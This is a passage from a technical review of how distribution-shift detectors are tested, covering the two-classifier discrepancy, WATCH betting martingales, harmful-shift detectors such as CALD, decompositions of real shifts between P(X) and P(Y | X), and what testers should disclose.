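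Altering the labels left P(X) unchanged, so the input distances correctly gave every covariate-shift pair the higher value, which is why their AUC is zero. The five measures in the middle are flawed for this purpose. Several of them train a model on one dataset and evaluate it on the other, where it may have to extrapolate. In one simulation with no change in P(Y | X), such a score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, while D stayed between −0.002 and 0.002.

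The tie for first place is stronger evidence for the quantity than for Oda's way of estimating it. The two estimators perform differently when there are many inputs. Oda added irrelevant inputs to a problem with two informative ones. With 6,000 rows in each dataset, the nearest-neighbor estimate had an AUC of 0.72 at 64 inputs and did no better than chance at 256 or more. The two-classifier estimate kept an AUC of 1.0 up to 128 inputs with random forests, and up to 256 with gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees.

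A poor classifier can make the measured value of D misleading. If the first classifier's loss is ε₁ above the best possible and the second's is ε₂ above, the measured value is D + ε₁ − ε₂. Oda constructed a case where this produces a false signal. Only the spread of the inputs changed, so the log density ratio was quadratic in x, and a linear logistic regression could not represent it. The second classifier could use the response, which carried information about the same quadratic term. The excess losses were 0.1492 and 0.1255, so the measured value was +0.0237, about the size of the genuine signal in the two-by-two example, although the true D was zero. With gradient boosting, the measured value fell to −0.003.

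Hu and Lei's test had no power with linear logistic regression when the spread of the inputs changed. Here the same mismatch makes a shift appear where there is none. A benchmark that contained only linear tilts would not reveal either problem.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

If a test with a false alarm rate of 5 percent runs every day for 30 days on independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. In Singh's simulation, the number of false alarms also depended strongly on the daily batch size. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30, over five runs.

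| Batch size | Population Stability Index | Classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Density difference | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first two detectors use fixed thresholds, 0.2 for the Population Stability Index and 60 percent for the classifier's ranking score, which do not adjust for the extra noise in small batches. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, noise alone gives the index an average value of about 9/n for a batch of n. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18 for every feature, just below the 0.2 threshold. The other three detectors use p-values, which account for batch size.

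Singh did not match the false alarm rates before comparing detection. When people's ages rose by five years, the index raised an alarm on 40 percent of days and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 30 percent. But the index also raised eight times as many false alarms as the test, so its higher detection rate doesn't show that it is more sensitive.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms. The detailed results do not support this. The corrected and uncorrected versions had identical counts at every batch size, possibly because both ran with the same settings. Whatever the reason, the experiment can't show the correction's benefits or drawbacks. The stated corrected level, 0.007, is also wrong for 14 features, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

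### WATCH: monitoring by betting

A monitor that runs indefinitely needs a threshold that remains valid however often the user checks it. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, builds on one that takes the form of a betting game, known as a conformal test martingale:

1. Score each new case by how badly the model predicted it, for instance by its absolute residual.
2. Turn the score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cases with larger scores. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
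3. Start with a wealth of 1. After each case, multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on earlier p-values. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so no strategy can expect a profit.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

By Ville's inequality, if nothing changes, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the user can check after every case forever and have at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. The test can also detect a real change quickly. If the model's errors grow so much that every p-value is 0.1, betting on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each time, and it passes 100 at the fourteenth case. WATCH spreads its wealth over several strategies because nobody knows in advance which way the p-values will move.

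An ordinary martingale of this kind tests the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so it can also raise an alarm for a harmless covariate shift. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a shift, WATCH starts estimating the density ratio and weights the calibration scores by it, as in weighted conformal prediction. The p-values are then uniform again if P(Y | X) has not changed and the weights are correct.

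If the weighted martingale still raises an alarm, at least one of these conditions has failed. WATCH reports an extreme covariate shift if the input martingale has also detected a change, and a concept shift if it has not. It would therefore mislabel a concept shift that arrives with a mild covariate shift as an extreme covariate shift.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, with 33,005 rows and 107 features. After 500 unshifted test cases, they drew the remaining 2,500 with weights exp(5·h(x)), where h favors younger and better-educated patients, who tend to have fewer and less variable health problems. The coverage of ordinary 90 percent intervals rose after the tilt, so the shift was harmless or even helpful. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and its intervals narrowed while their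 coverage stayed on target. The ordinary martingale was right to reject its null hypothesis, but the alarm was unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether the intervals still cover at least 90 percent of cases.

Whether the weighted martingale raises an alarm depends on how well the classifier estimates the density ratio. In a simulated shift that logistic regression could not represent, the martingale raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, but adapted and raised none when it used a neural network.

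To measure detection delays, Prinster and colleagues created concept shifts by adding to the responses a bias that depended on certain covariates. They compared WATCH with the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which here tracked how often the intervals missed the true response. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. The first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent. The other two are held to a looser limit, which allows a false alarm after an average of 20,000 cases.

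| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Miss-rate test, 1% limit | WATCH, looser limit | Miss-rate test, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the strict limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast. With the looser limit, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. The methods also have different null hypotheses. The miss-rate test raises an alarm only when there is evidence that coverage has fallen, while the martingale reacts to any change in the distribution of the p-values, including one that makes predictions better. So a shorter delay on harmful shifts doesn't show which method better separates harmful shifts from harmless ones.

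The limit on false alarms is also only approximate in the practical version of WATCH. Once WATCH starts to adapt, it compares every new case with the same calibration sample, so the p-values are not independent. The limit would be exact only if the calibration scores matched the true distribution perfectly.

### Simulated streams

In *What Changed?*, Oda turned the two-classifier discrepancy into a stream monitor and compared it with six other detectors, including a reimplementation of WATCH. The monitor compares a recent window of data with a reference window. It reports real drift if D is high, virtual drift if only I is high, and "incomparable" if I exceeds 90 percent of its maximum, because a low D would then be uninformative.

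Oda generated ten streams of each of four kinds. Each stream had 20,000 observations, with any change at the midpoint. In the SEA streams, the label depends on whether a combination of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and the change moves the threshold. In the STAGGER streams, one logical rule replaces another. The third kind had a pure covariate shift, and the fourth had no change. The table gives the results at the detectors' default settings. The first four detectors track a model's errors, and D3 uses a classifier on the inputs alone.

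| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All concept changes | 1,000 |
| WATCH, reimplemented | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 34–5,506 |
| Two-classifier monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda then calibrated the detectors on unshifted streams and evaluated them on streams generated with different seeds. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley could avoid them only with a threshold so high that it missed every SEA change. The SEA change is hard to detect because it has little effect on accuracy. On these streams, a model that was never retrained had an accuracy of 86.7 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for one retrained after each alarm. On the STAGGER streams, the accuracies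 were 60.4 and 86.2 percent.

WATCH was much faster when the change was large, with delays of 34 to 51 observations on STAGGER. On SEA, it detected two of five changes, after 821 and 5,506 observations. The average delay is 3,164 excluding the three misses, or 7,265 if each miss counts as the 10,000 observations left in the stream. Calibration also did not carry over to new seeds. WATCH raised alarms on two of five unshifted streams at every threshold Oda tried, which Oda attributes to unstable density-ratio weights.

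These results favor a method whose own author ran the tests, on streams designed around the distinction the method draws. WATCH ran only five times per setting, in Oda's code instead of its inventors', and the scoring did not count its ability to adapt the intervals. The monitor had no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses in 30, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent and its true miss rate as high as 12 percent.

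Oda also scored whether each detector identified the kind of change. Most of the other detectors do not report this, so Oda inferred it from the action they imply, such as retraining the model. Their score of 50 percent therefore reflects the scoring rule more than their output. In a separate experiment, identifying the kind of change saved labels. Retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels on the covariate-shift streams and raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. Retraining only after reports of real drift used no labels on those streams, and on the SEA and STAGGER streams it was as accurate as retraining after every alarm.

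INSECTS is a more realistic test because it uses real measurements of insects, taken at temperatures that the experimenters controlled. In the version Oda used, all five documented changes affected both the inputs and their relation to the label, with I between 0.26 and 0.31 and D between 0.13 and 0.24. There are no documented values to compare these with, but recurring temperatures allow a partial check. D was at most 0.03 between stretches that the temperature cycle suggests should be alike, about as low as within a single stretch.

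**Late labels.** D requires labels, so late labels delay reports of real drift. In Oda's test, when labels came 2,000 observations late, these reports came at 3,300 observations instead of 1,300. Reports of virtual drift were not delayed, because I needs no labels. A change like those in INSECTS would therefore probably be reported first as virtual drift and only later as real drift. A tester should measure the delay from the change, not from the first new labels, and record any wrong name the detector gives the drift in the meantime.

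### Detectors of harmful shifts

A user who cares only about performance wants an alarm when the model's error rises by more than a set tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for this with two confidence bounds. They compute an upper bound on the reference error once, from held-out data. They update a lower bound on the average error since deployment as labels arrive, and this bound remains valid under continual checking. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

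For example, if the reference error has an upper bound of 22 percent and the tolerance is 5 points, the lower bound on the new error has to exceed 27 percent. The test also works when labels arrive in delayed batches, and it makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It is conservative, so it detects small increases in error slowly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss rises more. A single delay figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the increase.

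Other detectors are designed to identify harmful shifts without labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on familiar data but disagree with it on the new batch. If they disagree unusually often on the new batch, the training data do not determine the right predictions there, and the test rejects its null hypothesis. Detectron can work with as few as ten new cases. Its formal null hypothesis is that P(X) has not changed, however, so a correct rejection does not prove that the shift is harmful.

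Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M is meant to raise few alarms when a shift doesn't harm performance. They tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data from internal medicine. CALD, from *When to Trust a PFN*, is a later version for pretrained tabular models. It briefly retrains a model's output stage.

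Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts, most of them from real datasets with different sources or groups. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. All detectors had a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent on unshifted batches of 128 cases. The table averages their published results for selected methods. They ran CALD on two pretrained models, TabICL and TabPFN.

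| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Model's confidence in its prediction | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

Maximum mean discrepancy would look excellent in a benchmark with only harmful shifts. But on one benign shift, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, it raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did. CALD's advantage depends on the model. With TabICL, it had the best combination of detection rate on harmful shifts and false alarm rate on benign ones. With TabPFN, it was no better than GradOrth on harmful shifts and worse on benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, and a real user would not have such data. They report that a fixed learning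 rate gives similar detection on average.

Detectors without labels cannot avoid errors of this kind. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, a model's accuracy falls only when more cases land in regions where the model tends to be wrong. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs cannot locate those regions exactly, so it also reacts when cases move elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with two simulated classes. Moving the inputs parallel to the boundary between the classes does not lower accuracy. CALD mostly raised no alarm when the inputs moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but it did when they moved by 2.1.

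Constructed shifts can test these detectors once the tester has measured the model's error on each sample. Some constructions are more informative than others:

- **A covariate tilt on the model's expected error.** The tester fits a model of the loss at each x, using rows outside the pool, and tilts on its output. A positive coefficient creates a harmful shift and a negative one a benign shift, both with P(Y | X) unchanged. A detector of harm should respond to the first and not the second, while an ordinary input-only detector should respond to both.
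- **A change in class proportions.** This can be nearly harmless even when it is large. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, the share of one class falls from 70 to 30 percent, but the classes are well separated. The best model for the original data would see its error rise only from 2.1 to 3.0 percent. That is benign with a tolerance of 5 points and harmful with a tolerance of zero.
- **Altered labels.** These suit detectors that use true labels, including the method of Zhang and colleagues, which needs only a few. Detectors without labels can't respond to them. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude concept shift from what CALD can find, so a tester should report these misses as a limit of the whole approach, separately from the misses on covariate shifts.

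A response split or tilt is harder to interpret for a detector without labels, because it changes both the input distribution P(X) and P(Y | X). If the detector raises an alarm, the tester can weight the original rows by the density ratio of the inputs to build a covariate shift with the same P(X). The detector will necessarily raise alarms at the same rate on both samples, even if only one of them is harmful.

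## Judging what a constructed shift shows about deployment

A detector that gives the correct verdict on a constructed shift may be ready for use, or it may only be free of programming errors. A test of this kind can support three different claims:

1. The code does what its authors intended.
2. The method behaves as its theory predicts when the theory's assumptions hold.
3. The method will work on the shifts it meets in deployment.

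Random partitions and tilts with known weights are good tests of the code, because theory often predicts the result almost exactly. On the untilted airfoil data, Tibshirani and colleagues measured an average coverage that matched the theoretical 90.2 percent. If the code had picked the residual one place too low in the ranking, coverage would have been 89.9 percent, and 5,000 splits are enough to reveal that difference.

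The theory behind a method usually covers a class of shifts, such as every covariate shift whose density ratio a classifier can estimate accurately. A linear tilt is only one such shift, and its density ratio is easy for logistic regression to estimate. A broader test of the theory needs nonlinear tilts, splits with flipped rows, and changes in P(Y | X), each at several strengths.

Results on constructed shifts support a claim about deployment only if the shifts in deployment resemble the constructed ones. The test cannot show this resemblance, because the tester chose the weights that produced the shifts it uses.

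Failing an easy constructed shift is more informative than passing it. Suppose half of the available detectors would work in a given deployment, and 95 percent of those and 60 percent of the others pass a test on a linear tilt. A detector that passes then has a 61 percent chance of working, up from 50 percent, while one that fails has an 11 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever nearly all good detectors pass and many bad ones do too. A detector that fails with five covariates, good overlap and a density ratio of the right form is unlikely to do better without these advantages.

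This applies only if the method could have passed. If the groups barely overlap, a test of P(Y | X) has almost no power. A detector that doesn't use labels cannot detect changes to them. Duplicate rows can also cause a failure that would not occur in deployment.

### What one dataset cannot supply

Reweighting and splitting only change how often each recorded row appears. The airfoil data contain four air velocities, so no choice of weights can add data at a fifth. The table lists changes that are common in deployment but missing from a simple tilt or split, with the nearest substitute for each.

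| Change in deployment | What reweighting or splitting lacks | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Values never recorded | Every row is a copy of an old one | Hold out part of a feature's range |
| New classes | The same | Hold out a recorded class |
| New measurement faults | Each row keeps its recorded covariates | Alter the covariates of labeled rows |
| Changes in how responses arise | Each row keeps its recorded response | Alter or simulate responses |
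| Several changes at once | One simple weight makes one kind of change | Combine weights and alterations |
| Gradual onset | There are only two samples, with no order | Increase the tilt step by step |
| Dependence in time | The tester draws rows independently | Resample blocks of consecutive rows |

**Measurement faults** are easy to mistake for a change in the population because both can produce the same distribution of recorded inputs. In the two-by-two example, half of the cases have X = 1, and a model that predicts Y = X is wrong 20 percent of the time. Suppose a fault in the data pipeline records X = 0 for half of the cases that really have X = 1. The share with a recorded X = 1 falls to 25 percent, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) in the recorded data doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the model's error rises to 35 percent. If a change in the population had reduced the share to 25 percent and left P(Y |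 X) the same, the error would have stayed at 20 percent.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reproducing both kinds of change on labeled data, then estimating the model's current performance and how much repairing the data would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally made both estimates more accurate.

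Singh and colleagues studied a real shift by taking a model that predicts unplanned readmissions and moving it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average and by 15.4 percent in a subgroup with 42 percent of the new hospital's patients. Their method attributed the drop mainly to the number of emergency department visits, a feature the two hospitals had extracted differently. After they corrected the extraction, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Tilting the academic hospital's data on the number of visits would have kept that hospital's definition of the feature, so it could not have reproduced the problem.

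**Changes in how responses arise** can be imitated with weights that depend on x and y if both outcomes occur at every x. Such weights can produce any new set of outcome rates, but the tester has to decide which rates change and by how much. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes changes in P(Y | X) between groups of patients to different standards of care and to unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations. A tester with only the old hospital's records does not know how these would affect outcomes elsewhere.

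**Simultaneous changes** may be the norm in medicine. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes changes in both P(X) and P(Y | X) as more common there than changes in only one. Ulichney and Coston describe another combination, in which a new hospital has a different mix of patients and the old hospital's records contain outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test or monitor.

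**Dependence in time** can invalidate a detector that works on shuffled rows. If each observation has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically with lag, 900 observations estimate the mean only as precisely as 100 independent ones would. A large-sample test of the mean that ignored this dependence would raise false alarms about 51 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

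Simulating realistic time dependence is also hard. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* presents a generator that learns cause-and-effect relationships from a real stream. When the generator imitated a stream of electricity data, it missed seasonal patterns in many features because the procedure for finding cycles had not detected them.

### How real shifts divide between P(X) and P(Y | X)

The best-known measurement for tabular data suggests that most deployment shifts are not covariate shifts. If they were, tilts would be a good model of them despite these gaps. The measurement comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studied five datasets from the US census and traffic records and divided each model's loss of accuracy between the change in P(X) and the change in P(Y | X).

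The division uses a shared distribution of inputs:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the input densities in the two populations. The shared density s(x) is low wherever either p or q is low, so it is concentrated where both populations have data. Weighting each population's rows to match s(x) gives the two samples the same input distribution. Any remaining difference in the model's error comes from a difference in P(Y | X).

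The table shows six natural shifts and one constructed shift.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
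| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

The constructed shift is a partial feature split on age. About 80 percent of the training rows came from people aged 25 or younger, and about 80 percent of the test rows came from older people. Age remained among the covariates, so P(Y | X) could not change, and the decomposition correctly attributed none of the loss to such a change. The loss was still larger than the loss from moving the income model from California to Puerto Rico, so a pure covariate shift can be very harmful.

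The change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87 percent of 169 pairs of populations with a loss of more than 8 points. (The paper's introduction gives 80 percent.) Because the pairs were chosen for their large losses, the result describes the causes of such losses, not how often each kind of shift occurs, and it leaves out the many shifts that do little harm. Many of the pairs share a state or city, so they are not 169 independent observations.

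*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common. It also finds that algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

Singh and colleagues independently studied the move from Nebraska to Louisiana with a different model and method. They too found that both kinds of change reduced accuracy in some subgroups.

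Missing variables are the usual explanation for changes in P(Y | X) in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which considers 7,650 shifts between places in census data, contrasts tabular data with images. People looking at the same picture usually agree on its label, so P(Y | X) is stable, whereas two people with the same census record may have different incomes for reasons the census does not record. Splitting on an influential feature and then dropping it therefore imitates many tabular shifts better than a covariate tilt does. The tester still has the dropped column and can use it to measure how much P(Y | X) changed.

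Shifts over time may differ from shifts between places. The change from 2010 to 2017 was the only natural shift in the table that came mainly from P(X), and Liu and colleagues found that covariate shifts were prominent only over time. A company that monitors one model in one market might therefore see more covariate shift than the comparisons between states suggest, but the evidence for this comes from a single dataset.

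The kind of shift also affects which method looks best. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. Under the constructed age shift, accuracy on the training population predicted accuracy on the new population well (R² = 0.84), but for the natural shifts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. A ranking of methods on a pure covariate shift may therefore not hold in deployment.

### What covariates explain in repeated experiments

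Researchers who repeat one experiment at many sites can check how well differences between the participants explain differences between the results. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies across 65 sites in *Beyond Reweighting*. When they reweighted one site's participants to match another's, the resulting intervals contained the second site's result less often than the stated rate, so the covariates did not explain all of the difference between the sites' results. They also cite research on welfare-to-work trials in which differences between participants explained less than 10 percent of the differences between sites.

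But on a standardized scale, the hidden conditional shift was usually no larger than the visible covariate shift. This gives some support for monitoring inputs, since a small change in the inputs would make a large hidden change less likely. The evidence comes from experiments on people and may not carry over to predictive models.

A covariate tilt breaks this pattern by design, because it changes P(X) a lot and leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. Large visible shifts often come with hidden ones, so a method might widen its intervals when P(X) shifts a lot. That method would look too cautious on a tilt, even if it suited real replications. Failing an easy test usually counts against a method, but a method can also fail because it relies on a regularity that the construction removed.

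### Hospitals, businesses and cloud computing

Few public datasets cover several hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) names eICU, a collection of intensive care records, as an exception. It also cites a study in which several leading methods for handling shifts failed to improve predictions of death across the eICU hospitals. Success on constructed shifts was evidently not enough to show that a method would help there.

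Some natural shifts do not change P(Y | X). In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the inputs of a fraud dataset changed over time, but performance did not drop significantly. A classifier trained to distinguish earlier from later transactions also did no better when the fraud labels were added to its inputs. This test is essentially Oda's comparison of two classifiers, and its result suggests a pure covariate shift.

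But the test has little power when fraud is rare. If the fraud rate doubled from 1 to 2 percent at every x, while P(X) stayed the same, the labels would reduce the classifier's log loss by only about 0.0009, out of a possible 0.693. A bank would care about this change, but the test could easily fail to detect it.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies the shifts in eight tasks that use business records, such as predicting payment terms or the shipping point. It describes four as mainly covariate shift and four as covariate shift plus concept shift. The evidence for the concept shifts is weak because the classification appears to depend on how much accuracy changed between validation and test data, and covariate shift alone can change accuracy.

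Natural shifts can also be much milder than constructed ones. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) presents a method that forecasts the workload of cloud servers and updates its model when a detector finds drift. A model that was never updated performed 5 to 86 percent worse under artificial drift, but only 0.9 percent worse under the natural drift in one of the two sets of records. The detector triggered 35 updates under natural drift and 42 under artificial drift, a small difference given how much less harm the natural drift did. *AdaptLSTM* interprets the lower count as a sign of caution, but it may equally mean that many of the updates were unnecessary.

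### Drift and violations in language-model prompts

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift*, divide shifts in text into observable and unobservable parts. They argue that established methods correct only for the observable part, which can distort model evaluation and optimization. So missing variables can't be ruled out for text, although they are thought to matter less there than in tabular data.

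*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested whether a visible change in prompts warns of worse performance. The method sets a threshold on a risk score for a language model's outputs, such as the probability that a text is toxic. It counts a score above the threshold as a violation and aims for a violation rate of 10 percent. After each output, the method adjusts the level that sets the threshold. It also gives more weight to earlier prompts that resemble the current one.

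To measure drift, they turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed the average distance from the current prompt to earlier ones, weighted by similarity. They compared the violation rate in the 10% of steps with the most drift to the rate in the other steps. They also computed the AUC, here the chance that a random step with a violation had more drift than a random step without one.

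| Data | Difference in violation rate (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five synthetic streams | +4.7 to +7.1 | – |
| MMLU, exam questions | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, texts by GPT-2 | −4.4 | 0.43 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, texts by Qwen2.5-0.5B | −2.7 | 0.44 |

High drift was associated with more violations on the synthetic streams. The relationship was barely better than chance on MMLU and reversed on the toxicity prompts. In all three sets of real prompts, larger jumps in drift at the boundaries between kinds of prompt were followed by fewer violations, with correlations between −0.66 and −0.25. The MMLU result met one of the success criteria that Opoku and Banahene had set in advance, but because of the reversal they decided not to call the measure an alarm.

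Similar prompts may be a poor guide to risk because the numbers that represent a prompt mainly capture its topic. Drift rose only from 1.354 to 1.362 at the boundaries between toxicity levels. On MMLU, the median risk ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across broad subjects, but the 90th percentile, which the threshold tracks, ranged only from 0.955 to 0.980.

The synthetic streams were misleading in other ways too. A fixed threshold kept the risk within bounds in only 33 percent of steps on those streams, compared with 87 percent on the GPT-2 texts. A simpler adaptive method worked best with the shortest memory of past prompts on the synthetic streams but with the longest on the toxicity prompts, so a tester who chose the memory length on synthetic data would have chosen badly for the toxicity prompts.

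The evidence is limited partly because the streams are also constructed shifts rather than records of deployment. The prompts and outputs are real, but Opoku and Banahene ordered the benchmark prompts by subject or toxicity. The models are also small. The method keeps correcting its own violation rate, which leaves less for drift to predict, so a fixed threshold might have shown a stronger relationship between drift and violations. The results are a good reason to doubt this measure of drift as an alarm, but not to reject all monitoring of prompts.

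### The case for constructed shifts

With natural shifts, though, nobody knows the correct verdict for certain, which is why testers construct shifts. Even the decomposition by Liu and colleagues depends on estimated density ratios. Their constructed age shift made it possible to check the decomposition against a known answer.

Testers can also repeat constructed shifts. A single natural shift produces at most one alarm, so a detector with 50 percent power has an even chance of looking as good as one with 95 percent power. With 1,000 random tilts, as in Hu and Lei's experiment, a tester can easily tell the two detectors apart.

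Finally, with a constructed shift, the tester can vary the strength of the shift, change one thing at a time and replace estimated weights with true ones. A natural shift has a fixed strength, and its true weights are unknown.

Constructed shifts are better for finding out why a method fails, while natural shifts are better for finding out how often it will fail in use. Singh notes that researchers mostly test detectors on one-off synthetic shifts, although monitoring in production is continuous. Tests can address these limits by adding natural shifts and realistic monitoring, and by basing some of the constructed shifts on past changes.

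### Fitting a tilt to a past shift

A past shift is useful because its responses are already known. For example, a bank that has loan applications from 2023, 2024 and 2025 and a model trained on part of the 2023 data could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the data pipeline.** Confirm that each feature has the same definition, units and source in 2023 and 2024. Otherwise the tilt may imitate a recording fault.

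2. **Fit the tilt.** Train a classifier on the covariates to distinguish 2023 from 2024 applications. Its log odds, minus a constant, give h(x) in the weight exp(h(x)). With logistic regression, the coefficients are the vector b of a linear tilt.

3. **Check the fit.** On held-out rows, train a more flexible classifier to distinguish the weighted 2023 data from the 2024 data. If it does clearly better than guessing, add curved terms or interactions to h. If 2024 contains kinds of applicant that were absent in 2023, no tilt will fit, and the bank should report their share separately.

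4. **Measure how much the tilt explains.** Compute the model's error on held-out 2023 rows without weights, on the same rows with weights, and on the 2024 rows. Suppose the errors are 20, 24 and 30 percent. The tilt then explains 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from a change in P(Y | X), poor overlap or errors in the weights.

5. **Vary the strength.** Multiply h by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and run the detectors on each version. At strength 1, the shift matches the bank's own experience. The effective sample size limits how far the series can go.

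6. **Test on a later period.** Fix every threshold and setting using the 2023 and 2024 data, then run the detectors once on 2025 in its original order, with labels arriving as late as they would in use.

The bank should report the result of step 4 in percentage points, not only as a share, because the two parts can cancel. If the errors were 20, 24 and 20 percent, the change in the inputs would have raised the error by 4 points and the change in P(Y | X) would have lowered it by 4, leaving the overall error unchanged. The bank should also repeat the calculation on resampled rows to see how uncertain the two parts are.

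Tests with covariate tilts are relevant to this bank if the tilt explains most of the loss, but if it explains little, tests with dropped features and altered responses deserve more attention. Ai and Ren's intervals require an allowance for a change in P(Y | X), and the unexplained part of the loss can help the bank choose it, although one past shift is weak evidence about the next.

The tilt can include the response. Training the classifier on both X and Y gives weights for the whole joint distribution, and comparing a simple formula for the weights with a flexible one shows whether the simple one is adequate. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) fits such a tilt without new labels, by reweighting labeled training data until their inputs match those of the new task. The method works only if the real shift has the assumed form. Choi showed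 that two tilts can produce the same distribution of inputs but different responses, so a good match to the inputs does not confirm the weights. The bank can avoid this problem by using the 2024 labels.

For data from several sites, the equivalent of step 6 is to hold out one site at a time. The number of sites then limits the conclusion more than the number of people does. As with ten test runs, success at ten out of ten hospitals is compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent at similar hospitals. A site used to choose the tilt or a threshold should not also serve as the final test.

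### What to disclose

A reader needs enough detail to rebuild the shift and to see which claim the result supports. A report of a test should give:

- the source of the data, the number of rows, and whether the tester shuffled them;
- the formula for the weights or the exact cut, with the scaling of the covariates, the treatment of ties, the share of flipped rows and the random seeds;
- whether sampling was with replacement, and which columns the tester dropped;
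- each detector's null hypothesis, the correct verdict for each construction and the reason for it;
- the overlap, the effective sample size, the largest single weight and the range of responses in each group;
- the number of runs and the false alarm rate on unshifted data that went through the same resampling;
- the method for estimating density ratios, and whether its form matches the constructed tilt;
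- how the tester chose the settings, and whether any shifted data influenced the choice;
- every shift the tester tried, including those on which the method failed;
- the results on a later period or another site, or a plain statement that there are none.

Researchers can easily leave out how they chose their settings. Opoku and Banahene disclose that they took the settings for their synthetic streams from an earlier version of the work, in which they had chosen them while building those streams. They fixed the settings for the real prompts before seeing any results, so their drift measure's weak performance on those prompts is more credible than its success on the synthetic streams.
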